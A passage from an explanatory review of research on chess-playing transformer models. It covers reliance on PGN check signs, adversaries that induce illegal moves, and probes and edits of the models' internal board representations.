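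Kutasov and Steinberg then deleted the check sign from the last move of a record, so that "Nd4+ 26." became "Nd4 26.", and prompted the model for White's reply. The thirty features almost never activated, and the probability of a legal move fell from about 100% to about 60%. They note that 60% is still higher than they would expect from a model that ignored the check.

Four participants in another short course, the Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford, tried to repair the weakness. The course lasts two weeks, according to its organisers' notice, *Apply for ARBOx4 deadline May 8th* (OAISI, 2026). The group removed every "+" from 10,000 games and trained the model further on them (fine-tuning), according to Yusuf's *Checking out models*. The table shows how often the model's move was legal when it was in check.

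| Model | Sign present | Sign removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.3% | 57.6% |
| Fine-tuned on 10,000 games without "+" | 97.9% | 92.2% |

The original model's results closely match those of Kutasov and Steinberg. Fine-tuning reduced the gap between the two conditions from 41.7 percentage points to 5.7, but the model did slightly worse than before when the sign was present. Its choice of move also depended less on the sign. It gave the same move with and without the sign in 43.2% of positions before fine-tuning and 63.0% afterwards.

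Both studies are short student projects, written up as blog posts. Their agreement makes the basic effect credible, but the explanations need more caution.

### Whether the model can detect check

Yusuf concludes from the fall to 57.6% that the model "genuinely does not know it is in check" without the check sign. Other results in the same two projects are evidence against this conclusion.

The model has to determine whether a move gives check in order to write the check sign, "+". When Kutasov and Steinberg cut game records off just before a "+", the model predicted the sign about 97% of the time. This test does not measure how often the model writes "+" after moves that do not give check, but a model that did so often would be poor at the task it was trained on.

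The checkmate experiment supports the same conclusion. PGN marks checkmate with "#" instead of "+", and Yusuf's group tested whether the model would write "#" at the end of each of 1,000 mating moves. It did so in 72.9% of cases when all check signs were removed from the record, and in 79.6% when the earlier check signs were left in. Of the wrong answers, 99.5% were "+", so the model wrote one of the two signs in more than 99.8% of cases, even when the record contained no check signs. It almost always detected the attack on the king, but it often failed to distinguish checkmate from check, which requires ruling out every escape.

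Why, then, does the model so often ignore a check when the sign is missing? A likely reason is that in its training data, a missing "+" was very reliable evidence that there was no check. Suppose that the arrangement of the pieces alone makes a check 97% likely, and that the training records omit the sign for one check in 10,000. If moves that do not give check never carry the sign, the probability of a check after a move without a "+" is

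0.97 × 0.0001 / (0.97 × 0.0001 + 0.03 × 1) ≈ 0.3%

The numbers are only illustrative, but they imply that an accurate predictor of PGN should rely on the notation more than on its own estimate of the position. Deleting the check sign therefore removes a clue and also gives the model false evidence that the king is not in check.

This would also explain the legal moves that remain. A transformer can draw on its activations from earlier characters, so some of the calculation made when it expected a "+" may still influence the reply. As a rough comparison, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* reports that small chess models never trained on replies to check still gave legal replies 33 to 37% of their probability. Chess-GPT's 57.6% is higher, but it is the share of positions in which the chosen move was legal, not a share of probability.

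The same paper shows that transformers can learn to respond to check without a check sign. Its models use one token per move and have a vocabulary of 1,970 tokens, too few to include every move both with and without the sign. A fully trained model with 64 million parameters gave 2% of its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check. A version that was not trained on replies to check gave such moves 48%.

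Yusuf suggests that fine-tuning forced Chess-GPT to develop a new way of working out check from the pieces. It may instead have taught the model to stop treating a missing check sign as proof that the king was safe, so that a calculation it could already do took effect. Fine-tuning used fewer than one game for every thousand in the original training set, but this doesn't establish the second explanation, because models can also learn a new response to check quickly. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, models that had never trained on replies to check learned the skill with at most 7.5% of the data needed from scratch, and with under 1% by a more generous count.

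The speed of recovery could still distinguish the explanations. In the same experiments, models that had learned to reply to check and then lost the skill regained it with 5 to 20 times less data than models that had never had it. Fine-tuning Chess-GPT on a few dozen games at a time, and testing it after each batch, would show how quickly it regains the ability to reply legally to check. The baseline would be a comparable model trained from the start without replies to check.

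### Captures and false check signs

The capture sign, "x", is also redundant, and removing it had a smaller effect. Yusuf reports that 99.1% of the original model's moves were legal with the "x" and 89.6% without it. Like a missing "+", a missing "x" is misleading, because its absence in the training records meant that the destination square had been empty.

Fine-tuning on games without capture signs made matters much worse. After 1,000 such games, only about 44% of the model's moves were legal, with or without the sign in the input. After 10,000, the figures were about 49% with it and 45% without it. Yusuf suggests that the "x" may be more fundamental to how the model reads a move because it is in the middle, while "+" is at the end. Removing the "x" also creates strings the model has never seen, such as "ed5" for the pawn capture "exd5". But the sign adds no information beyond what the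 model could work out from the position, and the share of legal moves also collapsed on ordinary records, which include the sign. A fault in the fine-tuning, which Yusuf also considers possible, seems at least as likely as a deep dependence on the character.

The group also added "+" signs at random to moves that did not give check. After fine-tuning on these records, the model made legal moves in only 50 to 51% of normal positions, whether or not the test records contained false signs. Yusuf takes this as evidence that the model relies heavily on "+". However, the model could have learned to ignore unreliable signs, and the fine-tuning on games without any "+" shows that Chess-GPT can play legally with little help from the sign. The loss of legality even on clean records suggests that the training damaged the model more generally. Fine-tuning on unaltered games with the same settings would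 show how much of the damage came from the fine-tuning itself rather than the false signs.

Of the three attempts at fine-tuning on altered notation, only removing check signs produced a model that depended less on the notation and still played well.

### Whether an opponent could use the missing sign

In an ordinary game, software records the opponent's moves and adds the "+" for check, so the opponent cannot leave it out. When the record is correct, Chess-GPT replies legally to 99.3% of checks, slightly below its average of 99.6% for all moves. Check is therefore hardly a blind spot for this model in normal play. The failures in the experiment came from records with missing "+" signs, which legal play would never produce.

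The weakness would matter if someone could edit the text before it reached the model, or if a program sent the model moves without check signs. It could also affect other models that read PGN. *Mixture of Masters* describes a newer group of chess models that use the same 32 characters, including "x", "+" and "#", but does not test them with those signs removed.

*ChessQA* (2025) points out that UCI notation has no check or checkmate signs. A model trained on UCI therefore can't learn to rely on a "+", but it has to detect every check from the moves alone, and an opponent who can give check can exploit any mistakes. Toshniwal and colleagues' model, which read UCI, left its king in check in 7 of the 26 positions where a different piece had to move.

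## An opponent that steers chess models into illegal moves

In the Othello detour test, the experimenters chose replacement moves at random or picked ones to which the model gave a low probability. Balogh and Jelasity, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, instead presented programs that look for moves likely to cause a mistake. Each program plays White against a chess model, makes only legal moves, and tries to draw an illegal reply. The most effective one succeeded in at least 97% of games against every model trained on random games. Against a model trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in about 39% of games, and in 67 to 86% when the games began with random moves.

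In this kind of experiment, a program called the *adversary* attacks a model called the *victim*. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked games in which the victim makes the error the attack is designed to cause.

### Twenty-four models

Balogh and Jelasity trained one model for each combination of six collections of games and four training methods. All 24 have the GPT-2 architecture, with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, and read UCI notation. Three of the collections consist of random legal games and contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million games. The other three, which Balogh and Jelasity call curated, contain purposeful play:

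- 500,000 good-quality games from Millionbase, the database that Toshniwal and colleagues used
- 8 million games in which Stockfish played White against chess programs of varying strength
- 16 million human games from Lichess

The Stockfish and Lichess games come from Karvonen's work on Chess-GPT. Balogh and Jelasity removed all games longer than 150 moves, counting each player's moves separately, so no model trained on a game that went beyond turn 75.

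Two of the training methods have different prediction targets. Next-token prediction trains the model to predict the move played in the recorded game, while what Balogh and Jelasity call the probability distribution objective trains it to predict all the legal moves. This objective assigns equal probability to every square that holds a movable piece, then equal probability to each legal destination of the chosen piece. At the start of a game, White can move eight pawns and two knights, so each of their squares has a target of 10%, and each piece's two destinations have targets of 50%. A next-token model trained on human games would instead learn to put most of its probability on a few popular first moves.

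The remaining two methods add a *board probe* to each of these. A board probe is a small classifier trained to read the position from a model's internal activations. Researchers usually train the probe after the model is finished, but here the two were trained together, in the hope of improving the model's own record of the board.

Only the six models trained purely by next-token prediction are move-sequence models in the strict sense. Training gave the others information that isn't explicit in a game record, such as the full set of legal moves or the location of every piece.

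Models trained on the larger collections did very well by the usual measure, the legal-move rate. It was between 94.65% and 96.71% for the two collections of 500,000 games, and at least 99.75% for the three largest.

### How the adversary chooses its moves

Each attack starts from the first ten moves of a game in the victim's training data, five by each player. Balogh and Jelasity used 1,000 different openings for each model. From then on, the adversary plays the move

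*a\** = argmax *f(s, a)*, taken over all *a* ∈ *W(s)*

where *s* is the game so far, *W(s)* is the set of legal moves and *f(s, a)* is a score for the move *a*. The victim replies by greedy decoding. If the reply is legal, the adversary scores its moves again in the new position. The attack succeeds when the victim plays an illegal move or announces the end of an unfinished game.

Balogh and Jelasity compared five scores.

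| Adversary | Score for a legal move *a* | What the adversary needs |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move oracle | Probability of the victim's most likely illegal reply to *a* | The victim's probabilities |
| Board-state oracle | Error of the board probe after *a* | The victim's internal activations |
| Adversarial detours | −*M(a\|s)*, so the least likely move scores highest | The victim's probabilities |
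| Random move | A random number | Nothing |
| Own move | *M(a\|s)*, so the most likely move scores highest | The victim's probabilities |

The detour score comes from Vafa and colleagues. Unlike in their Othello test, the adversary here controls only one colour. The own-move score is a baseline rather than a real attack. To measure it, the model plays both sides, and any illegal moves by White are corrected.

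### A worked example

Suppose White can play move A or move B. After A, the victim gives its illegal replies probabilities of 0.20 and 0.02. After B, it gives them 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10. The illegal-move oracle chooses the move with the highest probability for any single illegal reply, so it plays A (0.20 against 0.12). Balogh and Jelasity also tested a variant that adds up the probabilities of the illegal replies. The totals are 0.22 for A and 0.33 for B, so this variant plays B.

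Whether either choice works also depends on the legal replies, because a victim using greedy decoding plays an illegal move only if it is more likely than every legal one. Suppose the most likely legal reply has a probability of 0.35 after A and 0.11 after B. The victim would then answer A legally but answer B with the illegal move at 0.12, so the illegal-move oracle would have missed an immediate win by choosing A.

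An adversary could avoid such misses by checking which reply the victim would give to each candidate move. The oracle also looks only one reply ahead, so it can't set up a difficult position several moves in advance. For both reasons, the oracle's success rate is a lower bound on what an opponent with the same access could achieve.

The score can also differ from the victim's choice because the oracle scores whole moves, while the victim picks a starting square first and then a destination. Suppose the victim gives the starting square g8 a probability of 0.40, split equally between two destinations, and gives e7 a probability of 0.35, nearly all of it for one destination. The most likely whole move starts from e7, but greedy decoding picks g8 and produces a move with a probability of only 0.20.

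Balogh and Jelasity suspect that this mismatch explains a surprising result. They designed the summing variant for victims that sample their moves, but it did somewhat worse than the main oracle against sampling and slightly better against greedy decoding.

### Success rates

The table shows the attack success rates against four of the models trained by next-token prediction.

| Adversary | 500,000 random games | 2 million random | 10 million random | 16 million human |
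|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move oracle | 99.6% | 99.9% | 97.2% | about 39% |
| Random move | 95.4% | 85.4% | 67.3% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial detours | 94.6% | 84.1% | 51.6% | about 7% |
| Board-state oracle | 88.6% | 77.9% | 54.1% | about 6% |
| Own move | 41.9% | 40.8% | 17.2% | 28.7% |

None of the 24 models is sound, and the illegal-move oracle was the strongest adversary against every one of them. The measured failure rate depends heavily on the adversary. For the human-game model, it was about 7% with detours, less than a fifth of the rate with the illegal-move oracle. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that detours do no better than random moves because the model treats most of the unlikely moves much like random ones. The board-state oracle was often weaker still, which is evidence that the probe reads information the model hardly uses when choosing a move.

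More training games made the models harder to attack. The oracle's success rate against models trained on random games stayed close to 100%, but the games grew longer. After the opening, the model trained on 500,000 random games lasted 20.9 moves on average against the oracle, or about ten by each player. The average rose to 27.9 moves with 2 million training games and 51.5 with 10 million.

### False endings

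The success rates count both illegal moves and false announcements that the game is over. Against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, the oracle caused an illegal move in 44.5% of games and a false announcement in 50.2%. An adversary that moved at random caused false announcements in only 16.4% of games, so the oracle evidently steers the model towards positions where it makes this mistake.

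The model can't have learned this from resignations, because every random game in its training data ended according to the rules. It may have trouble telling checkmate from an ordinary check, as Chess-GPT sometimes did.

A false ending breaks the rules, so it is fair to count it in a test of soundness. In practice, software could easily prevent many false endings by ignoring the end-of-game symbol while the game is unfinished and taking the model's next choice, which might be legal.

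False endings also help explain why the next-token model trained on human games failed more often than the one trained on 10 million random games when each continued openings by itself. Balogh and Jelasity report the two kinds of failure separately for the similar own-move test, where the human-game model produced false endings in 21.2% of games and illegal moves in 3.0%. The random-game model's rates were 9.2% and 6.0%. The human-game model's higher failure rate therefore probably doesn't mean it is worse at playing legally.

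About 70% of the Lichess games stop before the rules require it, by resignation, agreed draw or timeout, usually just after a serious mistake. A model that predicts an ending at such a moment is imitating its training data well. But early endings in the data don't always lead to many false endings. In Millionbase, 94% of games stop early, yet the next-token model trained on them produced false endings in only 2.9% of own-move games. It played an illegal move in 48.4%, so it often failed before an ending became likely.

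Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether the models recognise real endings, using 10,000 unseen games that ended in checkmate and 1,000 that ended in stalemate. A model passed on a game if it predicted the end after the last move and nowhere earlier. The next-token model trained on Lichess games passed on 31.2% of the games, and the one trained on 10 million random games passed on 68.1%. Training the Lichess model to predict all the legal moves raised its figure to 61.4%, because the target then includes an ending only when the game is really over.

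### Games longer than 150 moves

Many of the models fail almost immediately after a game passes 150 moves, the maximum length in the training data. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the models do not use an abstract representation of the board that works for games of any length.

The collapse alone doesn't establish this, because a simpler weakness in GPT-2 could also explain it. GPT-2 adds a separate learned vector to each place in the input, and training never updates the vectors for places beyond the longest training game. A model could track the board accurately for 150 moves and then fail because its input now includes untrained vectors. Removing longer games also taught the models the false rule that a game reaching its 150th move ends there, since this was true of every training game that got that far.

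Failures in long games seem to account for much of some success rates. In many settings, the reported shares for illegal moves and false endings add up to much less than the overall rate, and Balogh and Jelasity do not explain the difference. When the next-token model trained on 10 million random games faced random moves, the two shares added up to 25.7%, while the overall rate was 67.3%. The difference is tiny where games were short and largest where the average length approached 150 moves, so the breakdown may leave out failures after move 150.

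An opponent could exploit this weakness without access to the model's probabilities by keeping the game going past turn 75. The weakness lies in the length of the move record rather than in a particular kind of position, since the position could be quite ordinary by then. A model that plays well enough to win before then would be harder to exploit this way.

### Why the human-game model seems more robust

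The 10 million random games and 16 million human games contain similar numbers of moves, 969 million and 1.14 billion respectively. With next-token prediction, the model trained on human games was much harder to attack than the one trained on random games. In Othello, the model trained on random games was more robust, but its training set was also far larger.

One reason is that the human-game model played shorter games. Against random moves, its games lasted an average of 50.4 moves after the opening, compared with 106.5 for the random-game model. The human-game model has learned purposeful play and can presumably checkmate a random opponent, so it has fewer chances to make an error and seldom gets near the 150-move limit. When only the reported illegal moves are counted, the gap narrows from 67.3% versus 10.7% to 9.3% versus 4.9%.

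Another reason, according to Balogh and Jelasity, is that a model trained on purposeful games concentrates its probability on a few good moves. In the worked example, an illegal reply with a probability of 0.20 could not outrank a legal one at 0.35. A model of random play spreads its probability over many legal moves, so even a small error can make an illegal move the most probable.

This protection should weaken in positions where the model gives no move a clearly higher probability than the rest. To test this, Balogh and Jelasity started games with 20, 40 or 60 random moves in total, none of them taken from the training data, and attacked the next-token Lichess model from the resulting positions.

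| Adversary | Ten moves from a training game | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal-move oracle | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| Random move | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Adversarial detours | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| Own move | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |

A model with a legal-move rate of 99.85% made illegal moves in most games when an adversary attacked it from an unfamiliar position. Walker and Lyons found a milder form of this weakness without an adversary. Their networks reconstructed the board less accurately in random games than in human ones.

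The length limit may explain part of the increase, because a game that starts with 60 random moves has only 90 left before the limit of 150. But the oracle's success rate rose by about 28 percentage points between ten familiar moves and 20 random ones, a change that brings the limit only ten moves closer, so unfamiliar positions are the more likely cause of that rise. The own-move rate fell over the same step, perhaps because unfamiliar positions look less like those in which people resign.

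Karvonen attributed Chess-GPT's much worse play after random openings to the model imitating the weak players who might have produced them. But imitation can't explain illegal moves, because the Lichess collection contains none, whatever the strength of the players. To the extent that the higher success rates after random openings come from illegal moves, they show a real difficulty with unfamiliar positions. The figures combine illegal moves with false endings, though, and a false ending could still be an imitation of players who resign.

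After 20 random moves, the model trained on human games failed against the oracle 66.7% of the time, while the model trained on 10 million random games failed 97.2% of the time even from openings familiar to it. Training on random games did not make a chess model robust, as it seemed to in Othello. The difference may come from the more complicated rules of chess, but it may also come from the test. Vafa and colleagues did not use an adversary that tried to induce illegal moves, so the nearly perfect Othello model might also do worse against one.

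### Training on every legal move

Next-token training on good games does little to teach a model the difference between illegal moves and bad ones. Training with all the legal moves as the target addresses this directly, but the resulting models failed more often in most comparisons. The table gives the success rates of two adversaries, one that plays random moves and the summing variant of the oracle.

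| Training games | Random moves: next-token | Random moves: all legal moves | Summing oracle: next-token | Summing oracle: all legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95.4% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 85.4% | 93.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 67.3% | 87.4% | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| 500,000 Millionbase | 82.3% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 million Stockfish | 14.9% | 91.3% | 64.4% | 98.5% |
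| 16 million Lichess | 10.7% | 91.4% | 48.1% | 95.1% |

For the Lichess games, the new target raised the legal-move rate from 99.85 to 99.98%, but the success rate of an opponent playing random moves also rose, from 10.7 to 91.4%. Longer games probably explain most of this. The new target treats all destinations of a piece alike, so training does not favor a checkmate over a pointless move. The model's games lasted an average of 131.7 moves after the ten-move opening, which is close to the training limit. The breakdown attributes only 15.1% of the games to illegal moves. This is still three times the 4.9% for the next-token model, but the games were also more than twice as long.

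Balogh and Jelasity nevertheless consider this target a better way to teach the rules, because the models usually last longer under attack. Game length is a fair measure of resistance when nearly every game ends in failure, as it did when the illegal-move oracle played the models trained on random games. With 10 million such games, the next-token model lasted 51.5 moves on average and the model trained on all legal moves lasted 81.4. With 500,000 games, the averages were 20.9 and 18.7, so there was no benefit.

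Game length is a misleading measure when most games end legally. In own-move games, the average length for 10 million random games was 46.7 moves with next-token training and 125.5 with the new target. The next-token model failed in only 17.2% of those games, so they were short mainly because they ended legally. A better comparison would stop every attack at move 150, block false endings and count illegal moves per reply.

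Adding a board probe during training made little difference to the oracle's success rate. The rate went from 97.2% to 97.6% for the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, and from about 39% to 35% for the one trained on Lichess games.

### Sampling and computing cost

The attacks also worked when the models sampled their moves, which made them less predictable than when they always played their first choice. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the attacks with top-*k* sampling, in which the model draws each symbol from its four most likely candidates. Averaged over three runs, the illegal-move oracle succeeded in 95.8% of games against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, almost the same as before. Against the Lichess model, its success rate rose to 65.4%.

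Since the oracle's score assumes greedy decoding, Balogh and Jelasity take these results as a sign that the oracle finds regions of weakness and not just isolated errors. This is convincing for the model trained on 10 million random games, where the own-move baseline reached only 31.5%, but less so for the Lichess model, where the same baseline reached 62.3%, nearly as high as the oracle. Most of the increase for the Lichess model must come from sampling itself, which sometimes picks an illegal move or a false ending that greedy decoding would not have chosen.

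Sampling made detours much more effective, raising their success rate against the 10-million-game model from 51.6% to 94.4%, close to the oracle's. Top-*p* sampling, in which the model draws from the smallest set of symbols whose combined probability is at least 90%, gave similar results overall.

The oracle is the slowest adversary because it has to calculate the victim's replies to every legal move. Against the models trained on random games, it took about 7 to 35 seconds per game on a single H100, a processor used in AI data centres. That is 10 to 20 times as long as an attack that runs the model once per move, but far less than the training time, which was up to 37 hours on the same processor.

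### The same attacks on LLaMA models

In an appendix, Balogh and Jelasity report results for another 24 models, which used the architecture of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, with the same games, training methods and model size. The illegal-move oracle succeeded in at least 97.9% of games against every model except those trained by next-token prediction on Stockfish or Lichess games, with or without a board probe. Without the probe, it succeeded in 83.8% of games against the Stockfish model and 65.9% against the Lichess model. The Lichess figure is well above the 39% for GPT-2.

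Most of the LLaMA models' errors occurred before move 150, so the attack's success does not depend on the length limit. The models still showed a bias towards 150 moves, but some of those trained on all legal moves continued to play legally beyond that point. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that this is because LLaMA encodes the distances between symbols instead of using a separate vector for each position in the input. If so, GPT-2's sudden collapse is at least partly due to its position vectors.

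### The kinds of illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity sorted the failures into seven types. The examples below all come from the position after e2e4 e7e5 g1f3, with Black to move.

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| No piece on the starting square | e7e6, although the pawn has left e7 |
| Moving the opponent's piece | f3g5, with White's knight |
| Moving a piece that has no legal move | a8a6, with a rook shut in by its own pawn |
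| Moving a movable piece in the wrong direction | b8b6, with a knight |
| Other illegal moves, such as jumping over a piece | d8d6, with the queen passing through the pawn on d7 |
| Text that is not a move | e8q |
| False ending | Announcing that the game is over |

Attempts to move an immovable piece and the mixed category of other illegal moves were among the most common errors for all the models. The illegal-move oracle caused more errors of these two kinds, and more moves in the wrong direction, than the other adversaries did.

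Balogh and Jelasity note that only an attempt to move a missing piece or an opponent's piece clearly shows that the model has tracked the board incorrectly. A model that tries to move a trapped rook may have lost track of the pawn in front of it, or it may have applied the rules incorrectly to the right position. The category of immovable pieces also includes those that can't move because the king is in check and none of their moves would end the check. The seven categories therefore do not separate blocked paths from exposed kings, the two main causes of error in Toshniwal and colleagues' best-trained model.

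Balogh and Jelasity also counted which pieces the models moved illegally, leaving out false endings and errors where the piece was missing or belonged to the opponent. Models trained on random games or on all the legal moves mostly made illegal king moves. The next-token models trained on the large curated collections made illegal pawn moves most often. These counts are not error rates for each piece, so a piece that a model moves often will also appear often among its errors. An opponent would need the rates to know which pieces to target.

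### What a real opponent would need

The illegal-move oracle uses the victim's probabilities, while an ordinary opponent sees only the victim's moves. This is not much of an obstacle for these models, because Balogh and Jelasity have published all 48 of them, along with 24 board probes, in *chess-models*. Anyone can search for a winning line on a private copy, and if the victim uses greedy decoding, the line will work again whenever the opponent repeats it.

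A success rate of 39% is also more serious than it sounds because an opponent can repeat a winning line. Roughly 390 of the 1,000 openings led to a failure, and the opponent needs only one of these lines. However, each opening fixes five moves by the victim as well as five by White, and the model might not play those five moves in a real game. Running the oracle from the normal starting position, with different first moves for White, would show how many winning lines an opponent can reach.

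An opponent facing a model that is not public would need a line that works without access to the model's probabilities. Balogh and Jelasity did not test whether lines found against one model also succeed against another, and they did not sort the positions before each failure by shared features, such as a king in check or a pinned piece. They showed that an adversary with access to the model can repeatedly cause illegal moves, but they did not identify a kind of position that a human player could recognise and aim for.

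## Whether these models choose moves from an internal board

The attacks on chess models show that the models make illegal moves, but not why. A model may have lost track of the board, or it may hold an accurate record of it in its activations but choose the move by some other means. In the first case, blind spots should lie in positions that are hard to reconstruct from the moves, and better tracking should remove them, whereas in the second it would change little.

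Experiments that alter a model's internal record of the board suggest that its moves depend on that record. Balogh and Jelasity, however, conclude from their own chess models that this dependence is weak.

### Reading the board from a model's activations

A board probe takes the activations at one layer of a model and outputs a guess for every square. In its simplest form, called linear, it multiplies the list of activations *x* by a table of learned weights *W* and turns the results into probabilities:

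*p* = softmax(*Wx*)

A chess square is either empty or holds one of six kinds of piece in one of two colours, which gives 13 possible states. Researchers train the probe on positions whose true boards they know. A linear probe can do very little calculation, so if it identifies the squares' states accurately, the model must already have largely reconstructed the board.

Li and colleagues used linear probes on Othello-GPT to label each square black, white or empty, and the probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer. A two-layer probe, which can do more calculation, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer of the model trained on random games. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained the difference in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so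 the same disc alternates between "mine" and "yours". To recover its colour, a probe has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. When Nanda and colleagues used the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe got 99.6% of squares right.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the board, but not that the model uses it. Karvonen's probes classified about 75% of squares correctly even on an untrained chess network. To test whether a model uses the board, researchers have to change the board encoded in its activations and check whether its moves change to match.

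### From accurate squares to accurate boards

Accuracy per square can make an internal board look more reliable than it is. Suppose a probe is right on 99.2% of squares, within the range of Karvonen's results for Chess-GPT. If errors on different squares are independent, it gets the whole board right in 0.992⁶⁴ ≈ 60% of positions. The table applies the same calculation to each model's best reported layer, except for Balogh and Jelasity's models, where it uses the last layer.

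| Model and probe | Squares right | Wrong squares per board | Boards entirely right, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games, two-layer probe | 98.3% | 1.1 | 33% |
| Othello, random games, linear "mine/yours" probe | 99.6% | 0.3 | 77% |
| Othello, tournament games, two-layer probe | 90.6% | 6.0 | 0.2% |
| Chess-GPT, 8 layers | 99.1% | 0.6 | 56% |
| Chess-GPT, 16 layers | 99.6% | 0.3 | 77% |
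| Balogh and Jelasity's next-token Lichess model | 97.0% | 1.9 | 14% |

The true shares of perfect boards are probably higher, because errors tend to cluster. A piece recorded on the wrong square makes two squares wrong. But empty squares are easy to classify and raise the average. Balogh and Jelasity found that their probes became worse at placing pieces as games went on, while overall accuracy stayed high because the board was emptying. Accuracy for the Lichess model is 97% across all squares, but 92% across only those that hold a piece or where the probe puts one.

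One wrong square can make an illegal move look legal. Yet the Lichess model plays legal moves 99.85% of the time, far more often than its probe gets the whole board right. Either most of the wrong squares don't affect the move, or the model tracks the board more accurately than the probe shows.

The tournament Othello model, for which the probe got about six squares wrong per board, is the one that usually failed after a single unexpected move. Poor tracking of the board may well be the cause, but a probe can also do badly because the model stores the board in a form the probe can't read.

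### Changing discs in Othello-GPT

To test whether Othello-GPT uses its internal board, Li and colleagues changed the colour of one disc on it. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified a white disc as black, or the reverse, and left the list of moves unchanged. Editing a single layer was unlikely to work, because later layers also draw on activations that still describe the original board. In one example, the next layer restored the disc's original colour, so they repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards.

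The edit succeeded if the model's predictions matched the altered board. When that board had *N* legal moves, Li and colleagues took the model's *N* most probable moves and counted the illegal ones included and the legal ones left out, so each wrong move counted as two errors. Across 1,000 positions, the average number of errors was 2.68 without an edit and 0.12 with one, and the latter is about one wrong move in every 17 positions. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have memorised the right moves for those boards, so this is strong evidence that its predictions depend on its internal board.

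Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with a simpler edit. At each layer they added *αp* to the activations, where *p* is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square and *α* is a scaling factor. Changing a disc's owner this way reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. Baldwin repeated edits of this kind in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (2024) and also reported nearly perfect results.

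These successes were with the model trained on random games. Karvonen reports that the same techniques gave poor results on the model trained on human games, which has the obvious weakness.

Nanda and colleagues also found signs that the random-game model doesn't rely on its internal board alone. From about move 30, it often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probe could recover all 64 squares. As the game goes on, fewer squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler clues may be enough. Edits still worked in these late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors. The model therefore seems to combine the internal board with shortcuts, and positions where a shortcut gives the wrong answer are a natural place to look for blind spots.

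### Removing pieces in chess models

Karvonen edited Chess-GPT's activations to remove a piece from its internal board. In each of 5,000 positions, he chose the piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square. He then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece. The edit raised the share of legal moves from 40.5% to 92.0% in the 16-layer model and from 41.0% to 90.4% in the 8-layer model.

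This test is weaker than it may seem because the unedited model fails mainly by moving the missing piece, so an edit that only discouraged that move would also score well. Moves that are legal only on the altered board, such as a queen moving to the deleted pawn's square, are better evidence. Karvonen also checked the edited model's moves against the original board, where 85.4% were legal. If this figure and the one for the altered board describe the same moves, at least 6.6% of them were legal only on the altered board, so the edit did more than suppress the piece. The edit was also imprecise, because in one example, deleting a pawn made the recorded positions of the other pawns less distinct.

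*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026), a preprint, applies a similar edit to a 12-layer model trained on 94 million Lichess games by people and bots, in UCI notation. The edit removes the piece on the square the model prefers to move from, within the first 35 tokens of a game. The preprint's summary gives a success rate of 88%, but this is the average probability that the model assigns to legal continuations on the altered board, not the share of edits that worked. Without the edit, the average is 41%.

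As a control, a random change of the same size as the probe's edit left the model's first choice the same in 98.75% of cases. The probe's edit left it the same in only 0.05%, so the effect depends on the direction of the change.

The preprint also describes an edit that doesn't touch the piece about to move. After e2e4 d7d5, the model gave a 75.8% probability to White's e4 pawn capturing on d5. The edit moved Black's d5 pawn back to d7 and Black's e7 pawn forward to e5, so the e4 pawn had nothing to capture and no free square ahead. The model then gave almost no probability to moving that pawn and 76% to moving the d2 pawn. A model that ignored Black's pieces would not have changed its move, though the evidence comes from a single, very familiar opening.

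The edits worked best between layers 3 and 7 and less well after that, although the probe read the board most accurately at layers 7 and 8. The preprint attributes this to late edits changing the board after the model has already used it.

### The evidence from Balogh and Jelasity

Balogh and Jelasity reached a different conclusion by probing the last of their models' 12 layers. Their board-state oracle, which chooses moves that mislead the probe, made the probe less accurate but was a weak attack on the models, as the previous section described. This suggests that the models hardly depend on the board that the probe reads.

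Training a model and its probe together made the probe almost perfect but did not improve the model's moves. For the Lichess model, the probe's accuracy per square rose from 97.0% to 100.0% after rounding, while the legal-move rate went from 99.85% to 99.83%. For the model trained on 10 million random games, accuracy rose from 95.5% to 100.0% and the legal-move rate went from 99.86% to 99.85%.

Balogh and Jelasity also checked the illegal moves that the attack on the probe produced. If a model chose an illegal move because it had misread the board, the move should usually be legal on the probe's board. According to the caption of their table, 19.3% of the illegal moves by the next-token Lichess model were legal on that board, as were 14.4% of those by the model trained on 10 million random games. The body of the paper defines the ratio the other way round, but only the caption's definition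 fits their conclusion. For 22 of the 24 models, most illegal moves were also illegal on the probe's board.

Some of these shares are based on few moves. The attack succeeded in about 6% of 1,000 games against the next-token Lichess model, so the 19.3% is a share of at most about 60 moves. For jointly trained models, a low share is close to inevitable because their probes' boards are nearly always correct, and a move that is illegal on the true board is also illegal on an identical board.

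Another comparison used the set of moves to which a model gave at least 1% probability. The boards from the jointly trained probes almost always implied the correct set of legal moves, while the next-token models' sets matched the legal moves much less closely. The 1% threshold causes the same problem here as in the Othello tests, because a good predictor of human play gives very little probability to legal moves that good players avoid. If it gives at least 1% to only eight of 30 legal moves, its set overlaps with the legal moves by 8/30, or 27%, however accurately it tracks the board.

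### What the gradients show

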